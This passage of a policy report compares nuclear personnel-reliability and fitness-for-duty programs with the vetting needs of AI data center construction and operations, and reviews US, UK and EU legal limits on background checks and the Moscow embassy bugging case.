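The NRC Office of the Inspector General also found weaknesses in the entry checks that Mobley and thousands of others went through. Many former employers confirmed only the dates of employment because they feared a lawsuit if they said more. The plant could then use another source, such as a coworker or even a pay stub, which shows that someone held a job but not how they behaved in it. The personal history form did not ask about foreign travel. NRC inspectors had no direct access to PADS, the industry's shared database, and one described looking over a plant employee's shoulder while the employee searched it.

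The audit is 16 years old and drew on fairly few interviews, with NRC staff, one plant's access manager and one screening contractor. Some of the gaps have probably closed since. The problem coworkers face is harder to fix, because they have to judge someone they work beside.

### Four reliability programs

The US military and the Energy Department monitor people who work with nuclear weapons, and commercial nuclear plants run a lighter program for everyone with unescorted access. Britain has a framework for companies whose staff do classified government work.

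| Program | People in it | Who decides | Regular review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel Reliability Program (US military) | Those who handle, maintain, guard or control nuclear weapons | A certifying official, usually the unit's commander | Continuous observation, plus security reinvestigation |
| Human Reliability Program (US Energy Department) | Employees and contractors with access to nuclear explosives or large amounts of weapons-usable material | An Energy Department official | Full recertification every 12 months |
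| Fitness for duty (US nuclear plants) | Everyone with unescorted access, including contractors | The plant's owner | Random drug and alcohol tests; yearly review by a supervisor |
| Personnel Reliability Framework (UK) | Company and subcontractor staff with government vetting for SECRET work or above | The government's vetting agency | Yearly check that the person still needs the clearance |

In the military program, which dates from the early 1960s, the certifying official interviews each candidate and reviews their security file, medical history and service record. From then on, people must report their own problems, such as an arrest or a new prescription, and any changes they see in colleagues. Military doctors tell the official about any condition or treatment that could affect someone's judgment. The official can suspend a person immediately while looking into a report, and can lift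 the suspension once the problem has passed. Decertification is more serious, and a decertified person normally needs approval from above the unit to return.

Part 712 of the federal energy rules sets out the Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program. Each year a supervisor reviews each worker's conduct, a physician and a psychologist assess the worker's health, a manager weighs the results, and the department's security staff review the file. Workers also take at least one unannounced drug test and one alcohol test a year. A supervisor who has a concern must take the worker off sensitive work at once and put the reason in writing within 24 hours. The rules treat removal as a precaution rather than a finding against the worker. A department official then decides whether to reinstate them, and anyone who loses certification can ask for reconsideration or a hearing.

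Under Part 26 of the nuclear rules, nuclear plants combine drug and alcohol testing with behavioral observation, the same duty to watch for and report worrying behavior that Mobley's coworker had. Plants test people before granting them access, after certain accidents, and when their behavior gives cause. They also carry out random tests, the yearly number of which equals half the number of workers. A first positive result keeps a worker out for at least 14 days, and returning requires an assessment by a substance abuse expert and further unannounced tests. A second positive result keeps the worker out for at least five years. Anyone who cheats on or refuses a test loses access permanently.

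Rule changes that the NRC proposed in June 2026 would halve the rate of random testing for most plant employees but keep the present rate for contractors, reactor operators and guards. They would also require refresher training every two years instead of every year. The NRC has also retired its separate procedure for inspecting fitness-for-duty programs, as the American Nuclear Society reported in April, but the NRC says its inspectors will still sample the plants' work in this area.

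The British framework is the closest fit for a company that relies on subcontractors. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* describes how a company must look after everyone it has put forward for government vetting, including subcontractors' staff. The center, part of the Ministry of Defence, began introducing the system in late 2021 and reassesses each company every three years.

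In Britain this monitoring is called "aftercare", and it is partly a welfare service. The company keeps a register of vetted people and reports events that could affect a clearance, such as a divorce, a disciplinary case or travel to certain countries. Its security staff must work with the human resources and welfare staff, who are often the first to hear about a debt or a family crisis. Managers and colleagues need a clear way to report suspicious behavior, even if they have no clearance themselves. The company can act on an incident under its own disciplinary rules, but the vetting agency decides whether the person keeps the clearance. Under the framework, companies should also consider how to monitor their people at clients' sites, where a maintenance contractor's technicians spend most of their time.

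### What removals and failed tests measure

The weapons programs remove far more people than could plausibly be spies. Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford University, compiled the military's figures in a 1991 article, *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*. The military's program decertified about 5,000 of nearly 120,000 members (4%) in 1975 and about 2,000 of 66,500 (3%) in 1990. The military now has far fewer nuclear weapons and needs fewer people to look after them, so the number removed each year should be much lower. The Energy Department does not appear to publish a yearly count for its own program.

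Drug and alcohol abuse, misconduct and medical or psychological problems were among the main reasons for removal. All of these are relevant to whether someone should guard a warhead, but the removals don't show how many people meant harm. The fall from 4% to 3% could mean that the force had become more reliable, that fewer young Americans were using drugs, or that commanders had become more lenient.

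Owners of commercial nuclear plants reported 1,174 failed drug and alcohol tests in 2025, the most in five years, according to Moltzen (2026), in *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations*. A record 293 workers were caught trying to cheat. The 2025 total is only slightly above the total for 2017. Draft NRC figures for that year, in slides published by SAMHSA, the federal agency for substance abuse and mental health, show 1,143 violations among 148,357 people tested, or 0.77%. Plants caught two-thirds of the violators before admitting them.

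Positive rates also depend on the kind of test. The NRC's *Fitness for Duty Program Performance and Trends and Regulatory Updates* (2022) gives draft results for 2021 in which 1.16% of pre-access tests were positive, compared with 0.60% of random tests on people already admitted. Some of that gap is expected if the entry check works, since people who fail it never join the group that faces random tests.

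Contractors fail both kinds of test more often than employees. Their positive rate is two to three times that of plant employees according to the NRC, and three to four times according to the 2017 slides. If contractors took half of the random tests in 2021 and failed 2.5 times as often, about 0.9% of them tested positive, compared with 0.3% of employees.

The difference is not a good measure of disloyalty. *Analysis of Human Reliability Program Data* (Chirayath, 2024) compared nuclear plants with the transport industries that the US government also requires to test their workers. It found similar positive rates, even though nuclear plants vet people much more thoroughly than trucking companies do. That makes sense if the tests mainly pick up ordinary drug and alcohol use, which a check of someone's identity, credit and past jobs often misses.

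Hostile workers who want to keep their jobs have a strong reason to avoid drugs. Even if they were three times as likely as other workers to fail a random drug test, failing 1.8% of the time instead of 0.6%, about 98 of every 100 tested once would pass. Nobody knows the true ratio, but it would have to be very large for drug testing to catch many of them.

The tests still have some security value. An addicted worker is easier to bribe or blackmail, because he needs money and has something to hide. Cheating on a test is more relevant than drug use, because it involves planning to deceive a security check. The NRC reports that attempts to cheat make up 25 to 30% of drug violations each year. Most involve a substitute such as synthetic urine, which people can use because they give the sample in private. The NRC wants to let plants use saliva tests for everyone, since a collector can watch the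 whole procedure. Having someone watch would also improve many other controls on a building site, where a worker often does a step alone and then signs a form saying it was done.

Random tests can also find drug use that colleagues miss. On July 17, 2025, a reactor operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee gave a sample for a random test. According to Moltzen, the operator carried out licensed duties two days later, before the laboratory reported on July 28 that he had tested positive for cocaine. He tested positive again when he tried to regain access. No supervisor had found a reason to send him for a test, although he was a permanent employee in one of the most closely watched jobs at the plant.

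### Bunn and Sagan's objections

Matthew Bunn of Harvard and Scott Sagan of Stanford, who study nuclear security, are the best-known critics of relying on this kind of program. Their paper *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) uses cases from armies, laboratories, banks and governments to describe ten mistakes organizations make about insiders.

The mistake most relevant to the Mobley case is assuming that someone will act on a warning sign. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, alarmed colleagues with his remarks about suicide bombing and holy war, but his superiors gave him favorable evaluations and promoted him. In 2009 he shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, described paranoid and delusional thoughts in emails to a colleague before the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that he had sent the letters,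 though he died before any trial. Reporting a colleague takes time, ends friendships and may end a career over nothing, so people wait for someone else to do it. Each person may also have seen only one odd incident.

Bunn and Sagan also warn against trusting people because they are familiar. Two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984, and she had known one of them for years. Wilkinson's squash-club acquaintance at Koeberg also trusted him because he was familiar. Organizations that take pride in their staff find it especially hard to imagine a traitor among them.

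One objection to screening is that even an accurate check cannot predict what will happen to a person. In 2004 a gang in Northern Ireland held the families of two Northern Bank officials hostage and forced the men to help steal more than £26 million. No interview or credit report would have predicted that, and anyone monitoring the men after they were hired would have had only hours to notice something wrong.

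Defenders of reliability programs reply that they never meant the programs to be the only safeguard. Mobley had no access to the plants' computers or security plans, so other limits still applied after his coworker kept quiet. Defenders can point to the thousands of people the military removed before they did any damage. Chirayath concludes from the testing data that it is important to make such programs a permanent part of nationally important industries. Supporters add that a good program gets people help early and lets them return to work, which gives them a reason to admit to a problem.

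The military's removals are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody can tell how many of the people removed would have caused harm. Chirayath's test results show that the programs find drug users, but not how many of those users would have caused harm. The critics' cases, like the contractor breaches, are mostly failures, so they prove that colleagues sometimes ignore clear signs but not how often.

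Bunn and Sagan would keep monitoring but object to treating it as a reason to relax other controls, and the defenders mostly agree. The two sides disagree mainly about how much an organization gains by asking people to report more. An independent review for the Defense Department in 2014 found that paperwork and repeated checks of medical records had come to dominate parts of the military program. If seeing a doctor can take someone off the job for weeks, some people will stop going, and the program will lose its best source of information.

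### A six-week job under another firm's foreman

A data center campus might copy the nuclear plants' program in full and then bring in an electrician for six weeks, in a crew whose foreman works for the same small subcontractor. With random testing at 50% a year, the electrician would have a 6% chance of being tested during the stay. Waiting 11 days for the result, as at Watts Bar, would take up about a quarter of the six weeks. The electrician would leave before the supervisor's yearly review was due.

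That leaves the people nearby, who can notice a change only if they know what the electrician was like before. Suppose something goes wrong at a random point in the electrician's six-week stay, the crew takes two weeks to notice, and a report takes another week to produce action. The program can then act in time only on problems that begin in the first three weeks, which is half of them at best. If only one crew in three reports what it notices, that share falls to a sixth. These numbers are guesses, but a shorter stay or longer delays would quickly bring the share close to zero.

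The operator's security staff are the least likely to notice a problem with an electrician, since they see him for a few seconds a day at a gate. The foreman sees much more of him, but mainly watches whether the work gets done. Crew members who have traveled with him from job to job have the best chance of noticing. Mobley's coworker had known him for years, longer than any one plant's managers could have. Rosendin's crews at Abilene were recruited from 37 states, and on a site like that some workers will have friends who have known them that long, while others will know nobody.

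A crew member worried about a coworker would normally tell the foreman. The report would then have to pass up the contracting chain, and the AI developer might be the last to hear. Each firm in the chain has a reason not to pass it on. The subcontractor may be unable to replace an electrician who comes under suspicion, and it can quietly move that person to a different site, which shifts the risk to someone else. The prime contractor may not want the owner to know that it brought in a questionable firm.

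Reporting works better if any worker can go directly to one security office for the whole site, and if that office can suspend a badge without asking the employer. The office should also tell the AI developer about any suspension that involves the data halls. A crew is more likely to speak up if the suspended person is still paid while somebody checks the report, and three ten-hour days at $60 an hour cost only $1,800. The person also needs to be able to return with a clean record, as in the Energy Department's program, because many reports will be wrong and some will be malicious.

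The training should describe specific acts to report, since short-term coworkers can recognize an odd act without knowing the person. Examples are borrowing a badge, photographing equipment, staying in a data hall after the job is finished, or mentioning an offer of money for a small favor. Mobley's coworker would have had little to report from such a list, but it would cover much of what Wilkinson did at Koeberg. Electricians also would not be asked to judge each other's religion or state of mind.

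The operator can detect some unusual behavior from site records, without depending on anyone having the courage to report it. If the badge system shows an electrician in Hall 3 when the work order is for Hall 1, a supervisor can ask about it the same day. The Industry Security Assurance Centre quotes British government advice to bring physical, electronic and personnel information together under one accountable person. On a large campus, different companies are likely to own these records, so the operator has to make sure its contracts give it the right to combine them.

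Watching workers by video is a poor substitute for having colleagues observe them in person. The NRC has proposed letting very small reactors with few staff observe behavior by live video. Pillsbury, a law firm that summarized the proposals, notes that someone assessing a worker remotely may miss cues such as the smell of alcohol. Video is also much less likely to show that an electrician has been unusually quiet for several days than that he opened the wrong rack.

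### Permanent posts that justify full monitoring

Full monitoring suits people who stay for at least a year and whose job would let them do serious harm without help. A site then has time to learn what is normal for them, and a change that it misses has longer to cause damage. At an operating data center those posts include:

- server technicians, and electricians who work beside the racks;
- controls technicians for the cooling and door systems;
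- people who run the badge and camera systems, and guard supervisors, who can admit others as O'Donoghue did;
- workers who store, count or destroy drives;
- permanent escorts, because Oakley was one.

A chiller mechanic who never enters the data hall and cannot change the control software needs much less monitoring, as does an escorted cleaner. Classifying every permanent worker as sensitive would repeat the military's mistake and overwhelm the security office with reports about people who could do little damage.

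The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues increases monitoring with access, from periodic checks at the lowest level to close monitoring of how people use protected computer systems at the highest. Monitoring computer use works well for engineers, who do almost everything through a computer, but a technician can work inside a rack for an hour and leave hardly any trace in the software. For technicians' posts, the operator also has to log when rack doors are opened and which parts and tools go in and out.

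The Energy Department's yearly cycle is a good model for the rest. The supervisor and the security office would review each person's conduct and access records, and ask whether the person has any problems to report. They would also check whether the person still needs access, as the British do, which costs little and ends some people's access without accusing them of anything. How much of the department's medical and drug testing a private company can copy depends on the law.

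The number of reviews and removals would be manageable. If 100 of the 500 or more permanent jobs at Meta's Richland Parish site were sensitive posts and each yearly review took ten hours of staff time, the reviews would take 1,000 hours a year, or about half of one full-time job. If the site removed people at the military's old rate of 3 to 4%, three or four technicians a year would have to stop work, some of them permanently. Supervisors with no spare technicians would have a strong reason to overlook a problem, so the monitoring budget should include the cost of cover.

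Technicians from an equipment maker may visit the same racks four times a year for six years. The operator sees them for only a few days each time, so their employer is much better placed to notice trouble at home or at work. A contract can require the employer to run the monitoring, name everyone it covers, and tell the operator the same day if it suspends one of them. The operator should also be able to audit the employer's records, because an equipment maker that loses a service visit for every suspension has a reason to underreport them.

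## Legal limits on vetting by private companies

Federal law requires a nuclear plant's owner to review the credit reports of workers such as pipefitters, give them psychological tests and send their fingerprints to the FBI. No comparable US law appears to require an AI developer to vet the people who build or service its data centers. The developer is subject to ordinary employment law, and it does not employ most of the trade workers.

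Many employment laws make exceptions for checks that the government requires, but a company vetting on its own initiative cannot use these exceptions. Its access to fingerprint searches is also limited, because the FBI generally opens its criminal records to private companies only where a statute authorizes it, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear plants. A 2004 law also lets companies that employ security guards request a check through participating states. An operator vetting electricians has to rely on commercial searches by name and date of birth, which miss convictions under another name and sometimes return a stranger's. Fingerprint searches are one of the two checks best suited to a large construction crew, but they are mostly unavailable without new legislation.

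### Citizenship requirements

Section 1324b of title 8 of the U.S. Code, *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*, generally forbids an operator worried about foreign spies from admitting only US citizens. An employer with more than three employees may not dismiss or refuse to hire a protected person because of citizenship status. The section protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents. Permanent residents lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. Workers on temporary visas are not protected against citizenship discrimination, although bans on national origin discrimination still cover them.

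An employer may restrict a job to citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or if the Attorney General finds the restriction essential for doing business with a government agency. A contract with a private customer does not qualify, so an AI developer can't make the restriction lawful by writing "citizens only" into its agreement with a cloud company. An employer may prefer a citizen when choosing between two equally qualified applicants, but this does not justify a rule against hiring noncitizens.

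Export rules contain no hiring requirements, according to the Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), though employers often think these rules give them an exception to the limits on vetting. The belief rests on a rule, explained in Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under US Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024), that showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States can count as an export that needs a license. But permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are "U.S. persons" under these rules and need no license.

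According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12, 2026, that it needed a license to release two of its models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The department lifted these export controls on June 30. Even if the controls returned, they would be a weak reason to exclude a foreign pipe insulator, whose work does not require access to a model. Keeping the insulator away from the servers would address the same concern.

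The maximum penalty for a first violation was $4,730 per person in July 2026, so a company whose citizens-only rule turned away 500 protected workers could owe about $2.4 million in penalties, before any back pay. The settlements below come from the Justice Department's *Settlements and Lawsuits* and other department documents.

| Companies | Conduct the department alleged | Payment |
|---|---|---|
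| Arnold & Porter and Law Resources (2018 project) | A law firm asked a staffing agency for US citizens with no second nationality | $56,500 penalty; up to $55,000 in back pay |
| Chancery Staffing (2020) | An agency followed a similar request from a law firm | $27,000 penalty, plus back pay |
| Burford's Construction (2024) | A contractor for electrical utilities demanded specific documents from permanent residents | $308,689 penalty |
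| Whirlpool (2026) | A factory demanded extra documents from noncitizens and dismissed those who did not comply | $125,000 penalty; $100,000 back-pay fund |
| OpenAI and its subsidiary Statsig (2026) | The companies discouraged US applicants for jobs meant for visa holders | $1.2 million penalty; $2 million back-pay fund |

The case against OpenAI involved fewer than ten positions. According to the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*, the company required applicants to mail in paper applications and advertised on late-night radio.

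The Burford's and Whirlpool cases matter more for a building site, because an operator trying to keep out workers with false papers could make the same mistake. When an employer checks the right to work, the worker chooses which of the accepted documents to show, and it is illegal to ask only noncitizens for more documents. It is safer to check identity for site access as a separate step, with the same requirements for everyone and records kept apart from the right-to-work files.

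### Criminal and credit records

The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an employer buys a background report from an outside agency. The employer must tell the worker about the report in a separate document, get written permission, and provide a copy of the report before denying the worker a job because of it. In *Syed v. M-I* (2017), a federal appeals court held that an employer had willfully broken the law by adding a liability waiver to the disclosure form. Willful violations cost $100 to $1,000 per person, so giving such a form to 5,000 workers could cost up to $5 million.

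The same law would probably cover a shared database of vetting results like the nuclear industry's. The law's definition of a reporting agency includes cooperative nonprofit groups that regularly assemble information on people for others to use. Data center operators who set up such a database would have to keep the records accurate and investigate disputes, usually within 30 days. Some states, including Texas, also have laws against blacklisting workers.

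Title VII of the Civil Rights Act limits how employers use criminal records. A hiring rule that applies to everyone can still be illegal if it excludes people of one race far more often than others and the employer can't show that the job requires it. In *Green v. Missouri Pacific Railroad* (1975), an appeals court struck down a railroad's refusal to hire anyone convicted of more than a minor traffic offense. Employers are expected to consider how serious the offense was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves. Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing such cases since a 2025 presidential order, but workers can still sue.

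A recent conviction for stealing equipment is a defensible reason for a data center to refuse a server technician, but a 15-year-old drug conviction is a poor reason to refuse a drywall installer who will leave before the servers arrive. Title VII has a separate exception for jobs subject to a national security program under a statute or executive order, but a company's private program would not qualify.

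State laws add further restrictions. California employers must usually make a conditional job offer before asking about convictions. Illinois employers can reject an applicant over a conviction only if the crime is substantially related to the job or hiring the person would create an unreasonable risk. Both states limit credit checks to certain kinds of jobs. Jobs with access to trade secrets can qualify, which might cover a technician who works inside the server racks but would be hard to argue for a roofer.

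California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) is a particular problem for counterintelligence because it gives workers the right to a copy of an outside investigator's report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they do not want to show a candidate the assessment. His concern is reasonable, but the right also lets workers find out when an investigator has confused them with someone else.

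### Lie detectors, psychological tests and drug tests

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from asking workers or applicants to take a lie detector test. The federal government may still test the employees of some defense and intelligence contractors. Firms that supply guards or install and maintain alarm systems may test applicants who will protect certain critical facilities or valuable assets, including proprietary information. A data center's guard company might therefore be able to test its recruits even though the AI developer could not test an electrician. Testing them would be of little benefit to the company, given the error rates that the National Academies calculated.

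After a theft, an employer may ask an employee to take a polygraph if the employee had access to what was stolen and the employer reasonably suspects them of involvement. The employee can refuse, and the employer can't dismiss them over the result or the refusal without other evidence.

Psychological tests come under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which sets different rules for each stage of hiring. An employer may not give a medical examination before making a job offer. Between the offer and the first day of work, it may give one if everyone entering that kind of job takes the same examination. After that, an examination must be job-related and necessary for the business.

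In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), an appeals court decided that a common personality test can be a medical examination. Three brothers in Illinois had to take several tests to qualify for promotion, including 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. The company said it used the answers to measure personality traits and did not have a psychologist interpret them. The court ruled against the company because the test was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness. A test that measures only traits such as honesty or work habits may not count as a medical examination.

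A nuclear plant can defend its test by citing the federal regulation that requires it, but an AI developer has no such regulation. An electrician may also have worked for the subcontractor for years before it sends him to the data center, so a court could treat him as a current employee, to whom the strictest rule applies. The yearly medical and psychological reviews in the Energy Department's reliability program would face the same difficulty if an AI developer adopted them, though they are easier to justify for a guard supervisor than for a chiller mechanic.

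Drug tests are easier to use because the Americans with Disabilities Act does not treat a test for illegal drugs as a medical examination, although it does treat an alcohol test as one. States have their own limits. California protects most workers who use cannabis off duty, but not those in the building and construction trades.

### Fingerprint gates and site records

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to give written notice and get a signed release before it collects a fingerprint or scans a face or hand. The company must also publish a schedule for deleting the data. Workers can sue without showing harm, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the state's supreme court held that every scan was a separate violation, and the restaurant chain estimated its possible damages at more than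 $17 billion. The legislature changed the law in 2024 so that a worker can recover only once for repeated scans of the same kind.

Even now, an operator that scanned 5,000 workers' fingerprints at a gate without signed releases would risk liability of $5 million to $25 million. It can avoid this by having each worker sign a release before the first scan. Texas, where the Abilene campus is, also requires notice and consent, but only its attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

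California's privacy law covers workers' data as well as customers'. A large company must tell workers what it collects and why, and must usually show them their data on request. That data could include the badge logs, camera footage and work orders that a security office combines to find someone in the wrong hall. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues lists whether monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois as an open question. Monitoring is possible in both states, but secret monitoring is much harder to defend, so an operator should expect workers to know roughly what its systems record.

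### Subcontractors' workers and unions

A company can't avoid these laws by having a subcontractor do the vetting. Arnold & Porter never directly employed the reviewers it wanted from Law Resources, but both firms answered for the citizenship rule. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* bars the law firm from imposing such a rule through an agency that jointly employs workers with it, meaning that both control the worker's job. Law Resources paid an extra $3,000 because an assistant had put the woman who complained on a "do not use" list.

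The agency or subcontractor is liable too, even if the customer insisted. The Justice Department wrote that Chancery might have avoided the violation if it had checked the legal basis for its client's request. The settlement required Chancery to obtain supporting documents for any similar request in future.

An AI developer that only refuses a site badge can argue that it has not hired or dismissed anyone. That argument gets weaker as the developer takes more control over the workers, for example by choosing individuals or setting their hours. The contract should therefore specify the checks, the reasons for refusal and who handles appeals, and leave the employer to find refused workers other jobs where it can. It should also settle who pays if the developer's instructions turn out to be illegal.

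Under federal labor law, an employer must bargain over working conditions with the union that represents its employees. The National Labor Relations Board ruled in 1989 that drug tests for current employees are a required subject of bargaining but tests for applicants are not. In 1997 it ruled that the use of hidden cameras in the workplace is also a required subject. The duty to bargain normally falls on the subcontractor, because the AI developer does not employ the workers. A subcontractor that has promised the developer random drug tests may therefore have to bargain with the union before introducing them.

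Construction unions often sign an agreement covering a whole project before work starts, which is the best time to settle vetting. The agreement can set out how long a check may take, whether a suspended worker gets paid, and how appeals work. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules did not stop an outside arbitrator from reviewing a nuclear plant owner's decision to deny a union member access. An operator that wants the final say over who enters a data hall should negotiate for it explicitly.

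### Britain and the European Union

British employers can ask any worker for a basic criminal record check, but it omits "spent" convictions, which the law treats as over after a period that depends on the sentence. Employers can get fuller checks only for listed kinds of work. Data protection law also requires a specific justification for keeping criminal records, so a company needs a reason to check workers in each kind of job. As in the United States, deeper national security vetting needs a government sponsor.

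The European Union is stricter about who may hold criminal records. Under Article 10 of its General Data Protection Regulation, a company may process them only under official control or where EU or national law authorizes it. A worker's consent is not enough, because regulators doubt that people can freely refuse a request from an employer. A check that is routine in one country may therefore be illegal in another.

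However, a 2024 EU regulation requires cloud companies and commercial data center operators to verify the backgrounds of employees, and where applicable of direct suppliers, if their role makes it necessary. The checks must stay within the limits of national law. The regulation gives a European operator a better legal argument for checking a server technician than most US operators have, but it doesn't give the operator access to every record it might want.

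### Three routes to government help

Thiergart and colleagues suggest going beyond private vetting through classified contracts, information sharing with the government and new statutes. The proposals have support outside the task force. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher's *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) argues that the security of leading AI companies is a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program that includes personnel security.

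A classified contract would bring a company under the Defense Department's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), 32 CFR part 117. Government investigators would then vet its people, and automated checks would continue after approval. The rule also covers subcontractors' employees. It applies even to workers who need no classified knowledge for their jobs if physical barriers can't stop them from seeing or hearing classified information. An electrician could therefore fall under it in an exposed data hall but might not behind a solid partition.

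A company must qualify before its workers can get security clearances. A government agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor it, and its senior managers need clearances. If foreign investors have significant influence over the company, it must limit that influence in ways the government accepts. It must also run an insider threat program and report information that casts doubt on a cleared employee. Subcontractors whose workers need classified access must qualify too, which would be a large task at a site like Abilene. Clearances normally go only to US citizens.

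The biggest obstacle is that a company can't request clearances just because its secrets are valuable. RAND notes that applicants must need classified information for their job and have a federal agency sponsor them. The government can generally classify only information that it owns or controls, or that is produced for it, so a commercial model's weights do not ordinarily qualify. A model built for an intelligence agency could qualify, as could a data hall reserved for that agency's work. Clearances therefore suit a separate government facility better than a whole commercial campus.

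Information sharing is less demanding. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* lists help with personnel vetting and data center security among the aims. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive intelligence to itself and give the company only a recommendation about access. That would ease Lyons's problem with ICRAA, but a worker who loses a job over an unexplained recommendation has almost no way to correct a mistake. A presidential memorandum also can't waive state employment law.

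Only a statute could give operators of commercial data centers something close to the nuclear industry's authority. An article in Just Security proposes a narrow federal law that would override ICRAA's procedures for defined sensitive jobs but keep its other protections. For vetting trade workers, access to the FBI's fingerprint records would be more useful. A law granting that access could cover only people who enter operating data halls without an escort, limit which convictions count, and guarantee an appeal. Congress has already accepted a similar arrangement for nuclear plants.

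### The case against wider vetting

Critics mainly object that wider vetting would exclude many people who pose no threat. Immigrants make up roughly a quarter of the US construction workforce, and tens of millions of Americans have some kind of criminal record. Black workers are more likely to have one, so a broad ban on people with records would repeat the discrimination that *Green* addressed. The past cases also give little support for a citizenship rule, since Oakley and Mobley were American citizens and Wilkinson was a South African who sabotaged a South African plant.

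Supporters of wider vetting are right that foreign governments put pressure on people through relatives at home, and that it would be naive to ignore this. But the risk justifies asking about specific ties rather than nationality. Just Security recommends that AI companies follow the model of US arms export rules, under which the checks for certain transfers cover regular travel to particular countries, contact with those countries' agents and continuing business ties. A naturalized electrician with no such ties would pass these checks, while a citizen by birth who was paid by a foreign sponsor might not.

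Privacy is harder to protect because a full vetting file contains debts, family details and past addresses, and a worker who needs the job can hardly refuse to provide them. The files would also be as useful to a thief as the records stolen from the Office of Personnel Management. Supporters answer that companies can limit what they keep and that nuclear workers accept similar questions. But nuclear workers have a federal right to see and correct the information, and a private program should offer the same right before asking for as much information.

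The trade association INSA (2020) argues for closer scrutiny of people on the grounds that insiders often show similar characteristics or warning signs. That finding comes from studying known insiders, so it does not show how many harmless workers have the same characteristics.

Wider vetting also shrinks a labor pool that is already too small. Suppose 6,000 qualified people apply for 5,000 jobs, 15% of them are not citizens, and 10% of the rest have a conviction. Excluding both groups would leave 4,590 applicants, too few to fill the jobs. An employer would probably respond by granting exceptions, rushing the checks or paying more, and the first two would undermine the purpose of the vetting.

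Supporters can answer that the full checks only need to cover the few hundred workers near the running servers, where the same exclusions would barely affect the site's labor supply. The exclusions would still be unfair to the people refused, and a citizens-only rule would still be illegal unless the government required it. But the operator could hear each appeal and find other work on the campus for those who don't pass.

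## Security during construction and at handover

Even if an operator can vet most of its builders only lightly, it can still control what they put into the walls, who closes them and when the model weights arrive. The US embassy in Moscow shows how long losing control of the walls can delay a building's use. Soviet workers began building it in 1979, and American diplomats did not move in until 2000.

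### Listening devices in the Moscow embassy

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on terms for building new embassies in each other's capitals. Each host country would build the foundations and structure with materials it supplied, while the embassy's owner could finish the inside of the top four floors itself, according to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*. Henry Hyde, then the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote in *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'* (1990) that the State Department accepted Soviet builders because it thought their labor might be cheaper and did not want to give them the right to work in Washington in return for using American builders in Moscow. US intelligence agencies, he wrote, were confident that they could find and disable any device planted in the building.

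The agreement gave the Americans control of the finishes but not the structure. Soviet workers cast concrete parts away from the site, with no American watching, and the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, hid devices in the structure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) describes devices at the joints between steel beams, reinforcing bars altered to work as transmitters, and a power source buried in a wall. Workers had also thrown loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse electronic scanners and metal detectors.

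Victor Sheymov, a KGB defector, warned the United States in 1980, about six months after work on the foundations began. He said the KGB would hide devices in the concrete and steel, and would later tunnel to the foundations and pass more devices up through the building. A National Security Agency team examined the site in 1982 and found serious problems, which the FBI confirmed. Work continued until August 1985, when the building was 65% complete. Hyde blamed the delay in stopping work on the State Department's disregard for counterintelligence and the intelligence agencies' belief that they could remove every device.

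The Soviet Union was much more careful with its own embassy in Washington. *The Secrets of Mount Alto* (Kessler, 1987) reports that Soviet experts found listening devices there too, including one in a toilet partition delivered to the site. From then on, they inspected all building material as it arrived.

| | Soviet embassy in Washington | US embassy in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Cast on site under Soviet supervision | Precast elsewhere without American supervision |
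| Drawings | Rooms marked only as "office space" | Offices identified by name |
| Watchers | About 30 for 100 workers | 20 to 30 for more than 800 workers |
| Materials | Full inspection, with X-rays of structural steel | Looser inspection, with priority for the schedule |

The figure of 30 Soviet watchers comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine. Kessler counted only eight people assigned to observe construction, but that would still be about one for every 12 workers, compared with one for every 27 to 40 in Moscow. An operator with 5,000 workers would need 1,500 watchers to match the Soviet ratio based on 30 watchers. Even the Moscow ratio, which failed, would require 125 to 190 watchers, so an operator has to decide which work is worth watching.

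X-raying the steel cost the Soviet Union an extra $50,000, far less than the American repair. In *Embassy Moscow* (1990), Hyde gave estimates of $202 million to replace the top three floors, $225 million to replace the top five, and $270 million to demolish and rebuild the whole embassy, but warned that such projections were unreliable. Congress eventually provided $240 million, about ten times the $23 million the United States had spent on the building by 1987, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee.

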